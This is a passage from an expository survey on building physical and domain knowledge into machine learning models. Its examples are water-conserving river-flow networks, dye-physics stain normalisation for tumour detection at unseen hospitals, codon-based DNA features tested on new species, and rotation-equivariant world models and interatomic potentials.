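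Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, then examined how much predicted river flow changes when basins around the Great Lakes warm by 4 °C while rain and sunlight stay the same. The models also received potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that soil and plants would lose if they never ran short. One formula for it uses temperature and day length, and exaggerates the effect of warming. Another uses the energy available at the surface. A realistic model should predict a smaller loss of river flow with the energy-based formula.

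Three conventional models did so: their predicted median flow fell by 17 to 25% with the temperature formula and by 6 to 9% with the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a fall of about 20% even with the energy formula, and almost the same fall with the temperature formula. The MC-LSTM also responded little to the choice of formula, so conserving water was not enough to reproduce the conventional models' response.

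Wi and Steinschneider therefore limited the trash cell. In their version, the predicted flow is

$$y_t=\sum_{d=1}^{D-1}h_{d,t}+\max(0,\ h_{D,t}-\text{PET}_t),$$

where cell $D$ is the trash cell and $\text{PET}_t$ is the potential evapotranspiration. If the trash cell releases 5 mm on a day when only 3 mm could evaporate, the other 2 mm goes to the river. With this limit, the network's response to warming closely followed the conventional models under both formulas. The cost in accuracy was small. In 71 basins absent from training, and in later years, the median NSE was 0.68 for the LSTM, 0.65 for the MC-LSTM and 0.66 for the version with the limit.

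The LSTM's error probably arises because warm days and warm places also tend to be sunny. Among pairs of American basins with nearly equal rainfall, a basin that is 4 °C warmer has about 20% less flow, but it also gets about 9% more sunlight. A network can easily learn the combined effect of both as an effect of temperature alone. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the country had the same error and predicted a 25% fall in flow around the Great Lakes. As with sea temperature and carbon dioxide in the climate emulator, a conservation law cannot separate two causes that vary together in the training data. The limit on the trash cell works better because it concerns evaporation, which the warming changes.

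The flood experiment measured errors against real rivers, while this test checks whether predictions agree with conventional models and with an assumption about evaporation. It therefore measures plausibility rather than accuracy, so its results do not contradict the flood experiment. The test also uses weather that may never occur, because it raises temperatures but leaves sunlight, humidity and wind unchanged. When Wi and Steinschneider also updated the fixed climate descriptions of each basin to match the warming, all three networks predicted implausible gains in flow at 15 to 40% of the sites.

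Satellite-based estimates of past evaporation give some further support. The limited trash cell's outflow matched them about as well as the best conventional models did, with a median KGE near 0.8, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 for the ordinary MC-LSTM. But the estimates also use the energy-based formula, so they are not fully independent of the constraint.

### Adding a drain

The routes by which water leaves a model can matter even when every version of the model conserves water. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, studied this with a mass-conserving perceptron, a small network with a single water store and learned gates that control how much water enters and leaves. They built 20 versions with different soil processes and trained each one separately in 15 basins. In some versions, water could drain out of the bottom of the soil and never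 reach the river.

The table shows how the drain changed a rescaled KGE, in which 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting the average flow.

| Region | Effect of the drain on the score |
|---|---|
| Arid | +0.16 |
| Snow-dominated | +0.38 |
| Rain-dominated, historical | −0.05 |
| Rain-dominated, recent, east | −0.08 |
| Rain-dominated, recent, west | −0.08 |

Farmani and colleagues attribute the gain in arid basins to real losses of water into deep ground. In rainy basins, they conclude that the drain removes water that should have reached the river. Yet the drain has a learned gate that can close almost completely, so a model with a drain can nearly reproduce one without it. The drain therefore makes the model more flexible rather than constraining it, and its harm in rainy basins must come from how the model trained or from overfitting.

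The large gain in snowy basins should also be treated with caution, because the model has no separate store for snow. The drain may compensate by removing winter precipitation that actually stays on the ground until spring. In one snowy basin the best version scored only 0.29, while an LSTM scored 0.69.

Over all 15 basins, the best single version had a median score of about 0.77 and the LSTM about 0.80. Choosing the best version for each basin raised the median to 0.81, but this comparison favours the perceptron because it uses the best of 20 versions in each basin, and the LSTM was again trained on one basin at a time. The test years, 2004 to 2014, came after the training years but were not chosen to have different conditions. The experiment therefore shows that the right water exits differ between climates, but not yet that choosing them correctly helps a model when a basin's climate changes.

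## Tissue from unseen hospitals and genes from unseen species

Scientists know how dyes colour tissue and how cells read genes, but no law connects a tissue image to a diagnosis or a stretch of DNA to its function in the way that the water balance limits what a river model can predict. Aguilar and colleagues turned this knowledge into features and tested them on tissue images from a hospital and DNA from species that were absent from training.

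### Finding tumours at a new hospital

To see whether breast cancer has spread, pathologists examine thin slices of lymph node under a microscope. Laboratories first stain the tissue with hematoxylin, which turns nucleic acids blue-purple, and eosin, which turns proteins pink. The exact colours depend on the manufacturer, the staining procedure, the storage time and the scanner, so similar tissue can look quite different at two hospitals.

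The *WILDS* (2020) version of the Camelyon17 dataset contains about 450,000 small square patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The designers reserved one hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive.

In the original experiments, an ordinary network reached 93.2% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital. Test-hospital accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs that differed only in random seed. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran this baseline and reports 96.6% on the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% on two unseen ones. At least part of the drop comes from the change of hospital rather than from harder images, because when the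 *WILDS* researchers moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Methods that use invariance among the training hospitals did not help. CORAL reached 59.5% and IRM 64.2%.

### How stain normalisation uses the physics of dyes

According to the Beer-Lambert law, each layer of dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it. If some amount of dye lets 10% of the light through, twice that amount lets 1% through. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If $I$ is the fraction of light that passes through, the optical density is

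$$\text{OD}=-\log_{10}I,$$

which is 1 for the single amount of dye and 2 for the double amount. A camera measures $I$ separately for red, green and blue, so each pixel has three optical densities. With two dyes they are

$$\text{OD}=s_H\mathbf v_H+s_E\mathbf v_E,$$

where $s_H$ and $s_E$ are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin. The stain vectors $\mathbf v_H$ and $\mathbf v_E$ describe how strongly each dye absorbs the three colours. The amounts depend mostly on the tissue, and the vectors depend on the laboratory.

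Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues (2009), in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*, estimate both from the image itself. Since no pixel can contain a negative amount of dye, every pixel's optical density must lie between the two stain vectors, in the plane that they span. The method discards nearly blank pixels, fits this plane, and measures each remaining pixel's angle within it. The 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles give the two stain vectors, and solving the equation above then gives the amounts. After rescaling each dye so that its 99th percentile matches a reference, one can redraw the image with reference vectors:

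$$I_{\text{new}}=10^{-(s'_H\mathbf v_H^{\text{ref}}+s'_E\mathbf v_E^{\text{ref}})}.$$

The rescaling assumes that differences in the strongest staining come from the laboratory. This assumption is less safe for a small patch than for a whole slide, because a patch crowded with cell nuclei takes up more hematoxylin in any laboratory.

### Was it the physics that helped?

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 60,000 patches from three hospitals and tested it on the distinctive hospital, which was not in the training data. They took the reference stain from a single training patch and chose when to stop training without using data from the new hospital. Their main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results are averages over five seeds.

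| Treatment of the images | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, new hospital | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.754 | 68.2% |
| Macenko normalisation | 0.996 | 0.984 | 94.1% |
| Standardising each colour channel | 0.997 | 0.987 | 94.1% |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.995 | 0.969 | 91.4% |
| One fixed random recolouring | 0.998 | 0.631 | 57.7% |

Normalisation reduced the distance between the average colour at the new hospital and that of the training patches from 3.0 to 0.4 training standard deviations. The AUC rose by 0.23 at the new hospital and fell slightly at the training hospitals, so the whole benefit was out of distribution, as expected from the argument for built-in knowledge. The results also varied much less across seeds, with the standard deviation falling from 0.059 to 0.001. This fits the argument that training data alone cannot determine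 how a model should extrapolate.

But the controls give little credit to the Beer-Lambert law. Channel standardisation involves no stain vectors and no logarithms. For each image, it subtracts the average red value from every red value and divides by the standard deviation, then does the same for green and blue. If a hospital changes every value in a channel from $x$ to $ax+b$, with $a>0$, the mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$, so

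$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The standardised image is therefore the same at every such hospital. Real staining differences are more complicated because a new dye also mixes the channels, but this simple correction worked as well as the physical one.

The fixed recolouring is a limited control because it applies the same transformation to every image at every hospital, so the hospitals stay as different from one another as before. Its failure shows that not every change of colours helps, but it can't separate the effect of modelling the physics of dyes from that of simply adjusting each image to its own colours. A better control would run Macenko's procedure without the logarithm, which would keep the adjustment and remove the Beer-Lambert law.

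Some outside knowledge still mattered, because standardisation assumes that a patch's overall colour and contrast are of little use in detecting cancer, which the network did not learn from its training data. Randomly changing colours during training introduces a similar assumption without building it into the features. This achieved most of the gain, but both built-in versions still made about a third fewer errors at the new hospital.

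All these comparisons use only one new hospital, and the unusual colours of its slides make it a favourable test for colour correction. A hospital whose slides differed in thickness or sharpness might benefit much less.

### Hospital signatures in large pretrained models

Pathology software is increasingly built on foundation models, large networks that learn features from huge collections of unlabelled tissue images. Despite the variety of these images, the features can still reflect which hospital an image came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such models on five cancer types from five centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at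 1.2.

A simple classifier on the features of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. Differences between centres also contributed to some diagnostic errors. When the features led to the wrong cancer type, the closest misleading images came from the same centre as the test image more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the centre had no effect.

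More training data has helped but has not solved the problem. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models using a revised robustness index that runs from 0 to 1. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and correlated at 0.692 with the amount of training data. Even combining stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the features did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres, so images from different hospitals probably differ in more than staining colour.

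In July 2026, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 models on Camelyon patches. A nearest-neighbour classifier recovered the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91 to 100%. To find out whether tissue or hospital shaped the features more, they calculated a margin for every patch,

$$\frac{d_{\text{hospital}}-d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}}+d_{\text{tissue}}}.$$

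Here $d_{\text{tissue}}$ is a patch's average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ is its average distance to the five nearest with the other diagnosis from the same hospital. A negative margin means that the patch is closer to the other diagnosis from its own hospital than to its own diagnosis from other hospitals. The median margin was positive for 13 models and negative for seven. Every model had some patches with a negative margin, and the share of patches without a positive margin ranged from 9% to 99% across models.

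Two comparisons in these results are evidence against larger models as the main remedy. H0-mini, a much smaller model trained to imitate H-optimus-0, had a median margin of 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the original. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary images rather than tissue, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the least accurate at recognising tumours. A model pretrained on tissue can evidently learn features of the hospital as well as the disease.

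However, a model can encode which hospital a tissue sample came from without relying on that information. The hospital could be predicted from Virchow2's features with 95.7% accuracy, yet Virchow2 tied for the highest median margin. Grisi and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. On Camelyon, the rank correlation for this relationship was 0.88 at hospitals from the training data but 0.64 at unseen ones, so the margin is a useful but incomplete guide to performance at a new hospital.

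Further training aimed at the problem works better than relying on scale to remove it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains for every model, with scores converging near 0.9. Contrastive training makes the features of images that should match more similar and those of other images less similar. The training loss therefore includes the knowledge that stains and scanners are irrelevant, as a soft constraint.

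### Three facts about genes as features

In their DNA experiment, Aguilar and colleagues used a network to predict whether a stretch of 300 letters came from a region that codes for a protein. DNA has four letters, A, C, G and T. A cell reads a coding region in groups of three letters called codons, and each codon stands for an amino acid or "stop". The researchers built three consequences of this into the features.

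The most basic is a rhythm of three letters, because some letters are more common at one position in a codon than at the others. To measure it for the letter G, let $u_t$ be 1 where position $t$ contains a G and 0 elsewhere, subtract the average $\bar u$, and compute

$$\left|\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)\,e^{-2\pi i t/3}\right|.$$

The terms largely cancel if G is equally common at all three codon positions, but add up if it favours one position, wherever in a codon the stretch begins. One version of the network applied this formula to its learned features. A fuller version also applied it directly to the four letters and added the other two facts.

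Stop codons (TAA, TAG and TGA) end the protein, so a coding region read from the correct starting position should contain almost none. The fuller version counts them for each of the three possible starting positions. Finally, it translates the codons and records how often each amino acid appears, because real proteins do not use amino acids at random.

The researchers trained all versions on 10,000 stretches of DNA from nine chromosomes of baker's yeast, then tested them on another yeast chromosome and, without further training, on five other organisms. The organisms differ widely in GC content, the percentage of DNA letters that are G or C. The table gives the AUC averaged over three seeds. The standard network learned an ordinary encoding of each letter's position.

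| Organism | GC content | Standard network | With codon rhythm | With all three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast (training species) | 38% | 0.745 | 0.903 | 0.962 |
| *S. pombe*, another yeast | 36% | 0.823 | 0.917 | 0.953 |
| *B. subtilis*, a bacterium | 44% | 0.667 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | 50% | 0.599 | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| *P. falciparum*, a malaria parasite | 19% | 0.606 | 0.905 | 0.960 |
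| *M. tuberculosis*, a bacterium | 65% | 0.459 | 0.718 | 0.750 |

### How much of the gain comes from the new species?

The informed network is far better on every species, including yeast, the species used for training. Its lead was 0.217 on yeast and averaged 0.255 on the five new species, so about 85% of the average lead was present before any shift. On tissue, by contrast, there was no gain at the training hospitals and a large one at the new hospital.

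From yeast to *M. tuberculosis*, the standard network's AUC fell by 0.286, to slightly worse than guessing, while the informed network's fell by 0.212. Whether the informed network was more robust depends on the scale. Its AUC fell somewhat less, but its error rate grew by a larger factor. It put pairs in the wrong order 3.8% of the time on yeast and 25.0% on *M. tuberculosis*, more than six times as often, while the standard network's rate roughly doubled, from 25.5% to 54.1%. The informed network made far fewer mistakes on both species, but the result does not clearly show that the built-in facts protected it from the shift.

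*P. falciparum* provides better evidence. The standard network fell from 0.745 to 0.606, while the informed network barely changed, from 0.962 to 0.960, so the informed network was more stable on either scale. The standard network's score varied considerably between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.098), but the gap of 0.354 between the two networks is much larger.

GC content may explain why the same facts work much better for the malaria parasite than for the tuberculosis bacterium. Stop codons consist mostly of A and T, so they occur by chance less often in DNA rich in G and C. If non-coding letters were independent, with A as common as T and G as common as C, 100 codons would contain on average about 9.8 stops at the parasite's GC content, 6.6 at yeast's and 2.5 at the bacterium's. The chance of finding no stops in 100 codons from a given starting position would be about 0.004%, 0.1%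 and 8%, respectively. A stretch without stops is therefore strong evidence of a gene in the parasite but much weaker evidence in the bacterium, which makes the stop-codon rule a less useful feature there even though it is equally true in both species.

The comparison also lacks some controls. The standard network's final classifier received a single summary of the sequence, while the informed versions also received features collected from every position, which could account for some of their gain. A version that measured a rhythm of four or five letters instead of three would be a good placebo. The standard network, which scored poorly on yeast, was also small and had little training data. A pretrained DNA model or more yeast data might close much of the gap.

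The researchers also used the genome annotations to orient every coding stretch correctly. A gene can lie on either strand of DNA, so someone searching an unfamiliar genome would have to check both, which gives non-coding DNA more chances to look like a gene. The test also included no species for which the built-in knowledge is wrong. In *Mycoplasma* bacteria, for example, TGA codes for an amino acid, so counting it as a stop would make some of their real genes look non-coding.

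## Rotation symmetry, from simulated robots to molecules

Rotation symmetry applies to many subjects, whereas the facts about dyes and codons each apply to one. The laws for colliding blocks and for forces between atoms have no preferred direction, so rotating the whole system rotates the outcome with it. If a model has this symmetry built in, its error provably does not change when the system is rotated.

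### Invariance and equivariance in two dimensions

Suppose a spring pulls a ball on a table towards a fixed point, which we take as the origin. At position $x$ the force is $F(x)=-kx$ and the stored energy is $E(x)=\tfrac12k\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring. With the ball at $(2,0)$, the force is $(-2k,0)$ and the energy is $2k$. A quarter turn moves the ball to $(0,2)$. The force becomes $(0,-2k)$, which is the old force after the same quarter turn, and the energy is still $2k$. The force is equivariant and the energy is invariant. For any rotation $R$,

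$$F(Rx)=R\,F(x),\qquad E(Rx)=E(x).$$

Now suppose that the ball lies on the horizontal axis in all the training data. The formula $(-kx_1,0)$ fits these data perfectly, but at $(0,2)$ it predicts no force at all. An equivariant model cannot make this mistake, because away from the origin every rotation-equivariant force in two dimensions has the form

$$F(x)=a(\lVert x\rVert)\,x+b(\lVert x\rVert)\,Jx,$$

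where $J$ is a quarter turn and $a$ and $b$ depend only on distance. Data on the axis show that $a=-k$ and $b=0$ at the distances they cover, which fixes the force in every direction at those distances. At other distances the symmetry gives no information about $a$ or $b$, and the model has to extrapolate like any other.

### Why turning the data leaves the error unchanged

Let $y$ be the correct label for input $x$. If the world has the symmetry, the correct label for $Rx$ is $Ry$. For an equivariant model $f$,

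$$\lVert f(Rx)-Ry\rVert=\lVert R\,(f(x)-y)\rVert=\lVert f(x)-y\rVert,$$

because rotations do not change lengths. Every example has the same error as its rotated copy, so a test set has the same average error however one turns it. This holds for any parameters, even before training.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves the same result for world models, which predict how a scene changes after an action. These models predict in learned features, so the features must also rotate with the scene without changing length.

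Wang trained world models on a limited range of orientations, such as 0 to 90°, and tested them on rotated copies of held-out data. In the 2D task a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table, and in the 3D task the objects are simulated clouds of points. The score is the error at the worst unseen orientation divided by the error at the training orientations. The equivariant model scored 1.00 in every run. A larger unconstrained network trained without rotated copies had a median score over five seeds of 12.7 in 2D and 17.2 in 3D.

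Wang warns against counting the 1.00 as evidence, because the theorem guarantees it and it only checks that the code is correct. The baseline's failure was not guaranteed, but the 2D baseline was weak to begin with. In one run, its error on the training orientations was already 1.14, worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

Nor does an equal error at every orientation have to be a small one. These are the 3D errors on the same scale as the number of training examples grows:

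| Training examples | Equivariant, any orientation | Baseline, training orientations | Baseline, random orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

At 512 examples the equivariant model's error is still 0.43, about twice the baseline's error on the training orientations. Each model predicts in its own learned features, so the errors of different models are not strictly comparable. But at random orientations the baseline does much worse than predicting no change, and more data from the wedge did not fix this.

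The 3D simulation also favours the equivariant model, because Wang built the simulation's dynamics from the same kind of equivariant operations as the model. A test on 40 recordings of a real robot arm does not have this problem. Both models had nearly the same error at the recorded orientations (0.003 and 0.004). Random rotations multiplied the baseline's error by 11.4 and left the equivariant model's error unchanged. However, Wang rotated the recordings in software, so the test did not involve a physical arm working in a new position.

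### Augmentation against built-in symmetry

Wang also supplied the same knowledge through augmentation, training the unconstrained network on rotated copies with the labels rotated to match. These tests used simpler models that predict the state of the scene directly. Adding copies covering every orientation reduced the error ratio from 67 to 1.06 in 2D and from 951 to 1.46 in 3D.

The copies have to cover the orientations that matter. When they covered only half the circle in 2D, the ratio was about 30 for the smallest network and dataset. It rose to 49 with 16 times as much data and a network 313 times the size of the equivariant model, because the error fell faster at the covered orientations than at the others.

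With full coverage and enough data, the augmented network had lower error across all orientations than the equivariant model. In this test, knowing the symmetry helped, but building it into the architecture was not necessary for accuracy.

Augmentation does not make a network exactly equivariant, and small violations can matter when each prediction affects the next action. Wang used the 3D models to steer objects towards a target. The final orientation error at unseen orientations was 1.40 times the error at seen ones for the plain network, 1.07 times for the augmented network (95% interval 1.01 to 1.12) and 1.00 times for the equivariant network. The planner that chooses the actions also has to be symmetric for the result to be exact. A planner that limits horizontal and vertical pushes separately allows longer pushes along the diagonal, which breaks the symmetry even if the model is perfect.

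A symmetry that a network learns from data may also be weaker on data unlike those it was trained on. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, the amount of data and the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. But in every class of model, equivariance was worse on test and OOD data than on training data.

Built-in symmetry has a different drawback, which is that equivariant layers often exclude some equivariant functions as well as the asymmetric ones. In one of Wang's tasks, objects twist each other with a torque that depends on a cross product. The cross product is equivariant, but the model's layers could not compute it. The equivariant model's in-distribution error was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for an unconstrained network. Adding cross products to the layers closed a median of 25% of that gap.

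Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, found a similar loss in performance on a task that labels the parts of 3D objects, such as the legs of a chair. A network that used only distances between points scored 79.1 out of 100 for the overlap between predicted and true parts. An equally symmetric network that also kept track of directions scored 84.3.

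### When the world breaks the symmetry

Gravity breaks rotation symmetry, so a tower of blocks behaves differently when laid on its side. One way to restore the symmetry is to supply the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene, as *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) does for simulated collisions. This approach works only if the designer knows what breaks the symmetry.

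Wang tested the effect of an unknown break in rotation symmetry by adding a term to the 3D dynamics that acts along one fixed axis, at five strengths from 0 to 0.8. This term makes the labels on rotated copies of old test examples wrong. An equivariant model would still get a ratio of exactly 1 on these copies, so testing on them would hide the problem. Wang therefore simulated new examples at each orientation.

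| Strength of the break | Training examples | Equivariant error, all orientations | Baseline error, all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 512 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The equivariant model had the lower error in 24 of 25 combinations of symmetry-breaking strength and data size. The exception, in the second row of the table, was a near tie that slightly favoured the equivariant model after ten seeds. The direction was consistent, but no single difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An approximately correct symmetry can therefore be better than none outside the training orientations. At the strongest break, however, neither model was much better than predicting no change. On the training orientations, the baseline was more accurate at every strength.

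These baselines were again trained without rotated copies of the data. Adding them would have trained the network on the same wrong labels, so augmentation would not have been a simple fix here.

A compromise is to add an unconstrained network to the equivariant one and penalise the size of its contribution. In Wang's 2D version with the strongest symmetry break, the weakest penalty let the model fit the break and reduced the error at the training orientations by a factor of more than 200 compared with the strictly equivariant model. But such loosely constrained models lost most of the protection against new orientations, with errors 34 to 45 times as high at unseen orientations as at seen ones.

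### When the data have a preferred orientation

Data can favour some orientations even when the law being learned applies equally to all of them. For example, a chair is still a chair when it is turned upside down, but most datasets contain only upright chairs. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) measure this bias in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* by randomly rotating half of a dataset and training a classifier to tell which examples were rotated. If the original orientations were already random, the classifier could do no better than 50% accuracy. It reached 98% on QM9, a collection of small molecules, and, depending on the set-up, 94 to 97% on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects.

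Random splits of such datasets hardly test rotation, because the test examples have the same preferred orientations as the training examples. The next table compares results on the original test sets with results on randomly rotated versions. The molecular task is to predict the dipole moments of molecules in the QM7b dataset. A dipole moment is an arrow that describes how a molecule's charge is distributed. Errors on this task are in thousandths of an atomic unit.

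| Model | Object accuracy, original | Object accuracy, rotated | Dipole error, original | Dipole error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% | 100 | 161 |
| Augmentation | 62.0% | 62.4% | 52 | 53 |
| Equivariant | 60.1% | same | 41 | same |

For objects, building in the symmetry lowers the score by about 18 points on the original test set and raises it by more than 40 on the rotated one. For molecules, it improves results on both test sets, even though the classifier could recognise the original orientations in QM7b about 90% of the time.

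Lawrence and colleagues attribute the difference to how well an object's orientation predicts its label. A model that saw only an estimate of the orientation identified the object's category 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. Equivariant and augmented models lose this clue. Whether that matters depends on where people will use the model, since the clue is reliable for a catalogue of upright furniture but not for a robot in a cluttered room.

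The preferred orientation of molecules comes largely from the software that prepared the data and reveals little about the properties tested. Symmetry may help with molecules because the same small groups of atoms occur at many angles inside different molecules. When Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9 molecules into small neighbourhoods, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 66%.

They also prove that, in linear regression with more parameters than examples, augmentation can increase the error even when the true label does not depend on orientation. This can happen when features that depend on orientation correlate strongly with those that determine the label. The unstable features discussed earlier involve the same trade-off.

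The trade-off was more favourable in the part-labelling task of Vadgama and colleagues. On aligned objects, a network without rotation symmetry scored 85.2 and the direction-aware equivariant network scored 84.3. On rotated objects, the first scored 31.6 and the second 84.2. Even when a similar unconstrained network was enlarged until each pass through the data took about ten times as long, it still scored about 33 on rotated objects.

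The equivariant network reached 85.4 on both test sets when it also received a set of reference axes for each object. These axes turn with the object, so the method recovers the useful information about orientation without losing the symmetry. However, the method requires knowing how each object is turned.

### Does the advantage survive more data?

A network can learn a symmetry from enough examples, so the constraint might become unnecessary as datasets grow. Brehmer and colleagues tested this with 400,000 simulated scenes of colliding rigid objects. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, using between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations for training. For the best use of $C$ operations, the fitted test losses were

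$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The equivariant model's loss was about half the non-equivariant model's throughout. If extrapolated, the curves would cross near $10^{27}$ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to determine whether they would cross at all.

When data were scarce, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as accurate as the equivariant one, provided that training repeated the same examples thousands of times. Augmentation made no difference when the models trained on plentiful data in a single pass. The comparison also measures compute by an idealised count of operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, so its advantage is smaller when measured by training time than by operation count.

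AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, lacks the rotation symmetry that was built into the part of its predecessor that positions the atoms. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in equivariant layers and used ordinary ones with augmentation. The model's success shows that accurate structures don't require built-in rotation symmetry, but the two versions differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of removing it.

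### Forces between atoms

The largest recent tests concern machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Chemists use the forces to simulate how the atoms move. When the atoms are rotated together, the energy stays the same (it is invariant) and the forces rotate with them (they are equivariant). Each force is also the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position, so the true forces conserve energy.

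Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and fitted the loss to $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is compute. A larger $\gamma$ means the loss falls faster as compute increases.

| Network | Rotation symmetry built in | Exponent $\gamma$ | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
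| Plain message passing | No | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Yes | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Yes | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Yes | 0.403 | 60% |

They conclude that symmetry matters more at larger scales. But all three equivariant networks have the symmetry, so it cannot explain the large differences between them. Those differences must come from other parts of the design, such as how many atoms each message describes and how finely the features represent directions. The gap between the plain network and EGNN reflects the effect of symmetry more closely, and it is much smaller.

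They also trained the plain network with a soft constraint, a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each example. The penalty left the exponent unchanged, and each training step took six times as much compute.

How constrained and unconstrained models compare depends on the unconstrained model's design. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) scaled up PET, a transformer-based network without built-in rotation symmetry. On large datasets, it could be both more accurate and faster than constrained models, although it often needed more passes through the data.

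They also give a rough estimate of which symmetries a network can learn, by counting the copies of each structure it would need to see at a resolution of 0.1 ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre). For an atom whose neighbours matter up to 4 ångströms away, covering all rotations takes about

$$\frac{4\pi(4)^2}{(0.1)^2}\approx20{,}000$$

copies, which is feasible because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms at many angles. Learning that the order of 30 neighbours does not matter would take $30!$ copies, or about $10^{32}$. Even models that researchers call unconstrained therefore usually build in that symmetry. The estimate suggests building in knowledge when it would take too many examples to learn, and leaving it out when it is cheap to learn and expensive to enforce.

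Energy conservation is harder to learn through data augmentation, because Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to augment the data for it. A model can enforce it by computing the forces from the slope of an energy, but this takes two to three times as long as predicting them directly.

### Small violations and long simulations

An accurate model cannot violate rotation symmetry by much. If its force error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every orientation, then

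$$\lVert f(Rx)-Rf(x)\rVert\le\lVert f(Rx)-Ry\rVert+\lVert R\,(y-f(x))\rVert\le2\varepsilon.$$

This fits *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026), which cites evidence that symmetry errors are negligible compared with a model's ordinary errors. Bigi and colleagues add that rotating the atoms to a random orientation at every simulation step prevents the remaining errors from building up systematically.

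Violations of energy conservation can accumulate, so a simulation can slowly heat up even though every force is nearly right. Real forces do no net work when the atoms return to where they started, but directly predicted forces with an error of $\varepsilon$ can add energy of up to $\varepsilon$ times the length of the path. Bigi and colleagues recommend predicting forces directly at most steps, which is faster, and computing them from an energy at the others.

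Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, checked 64 pretrained potentials for such problems without quantum-mechanical reference values. Their 14 tests measure how far a model departs from exact properties such as rotation symmetry and energy conservation. They convert each departure $d$ into a score $e^{-d/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is a tolerance fixed for that test. On the rotation test, models with built-in symmetry depart from it only by rounding error, while models that learn the symmetry from augmented data depart by more. A score near 0 means that the departure is several times the tolerance, but the departure may still be small compared with the model's force error.

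The tests revealed failures that did not show up in ordinary accuracy measures. In one case, further training reduced a potential's errors against reference calculations but damaged the energy surface so badly that simulations failed. However, a model that predicted the same energy for every arrangement of atoms, and therefore zero forces, would satisfy the symmetry and conservation tests perfectly.

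### New orientations and new chemistry

The potentials' held-out accuracy was mostly measured on chemistry similar to the training data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used 27,000 held-out examples from the same collection of neutral molecules, so their exponents describe in-distribution learning. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its forces are right for an unfamiliar compound.

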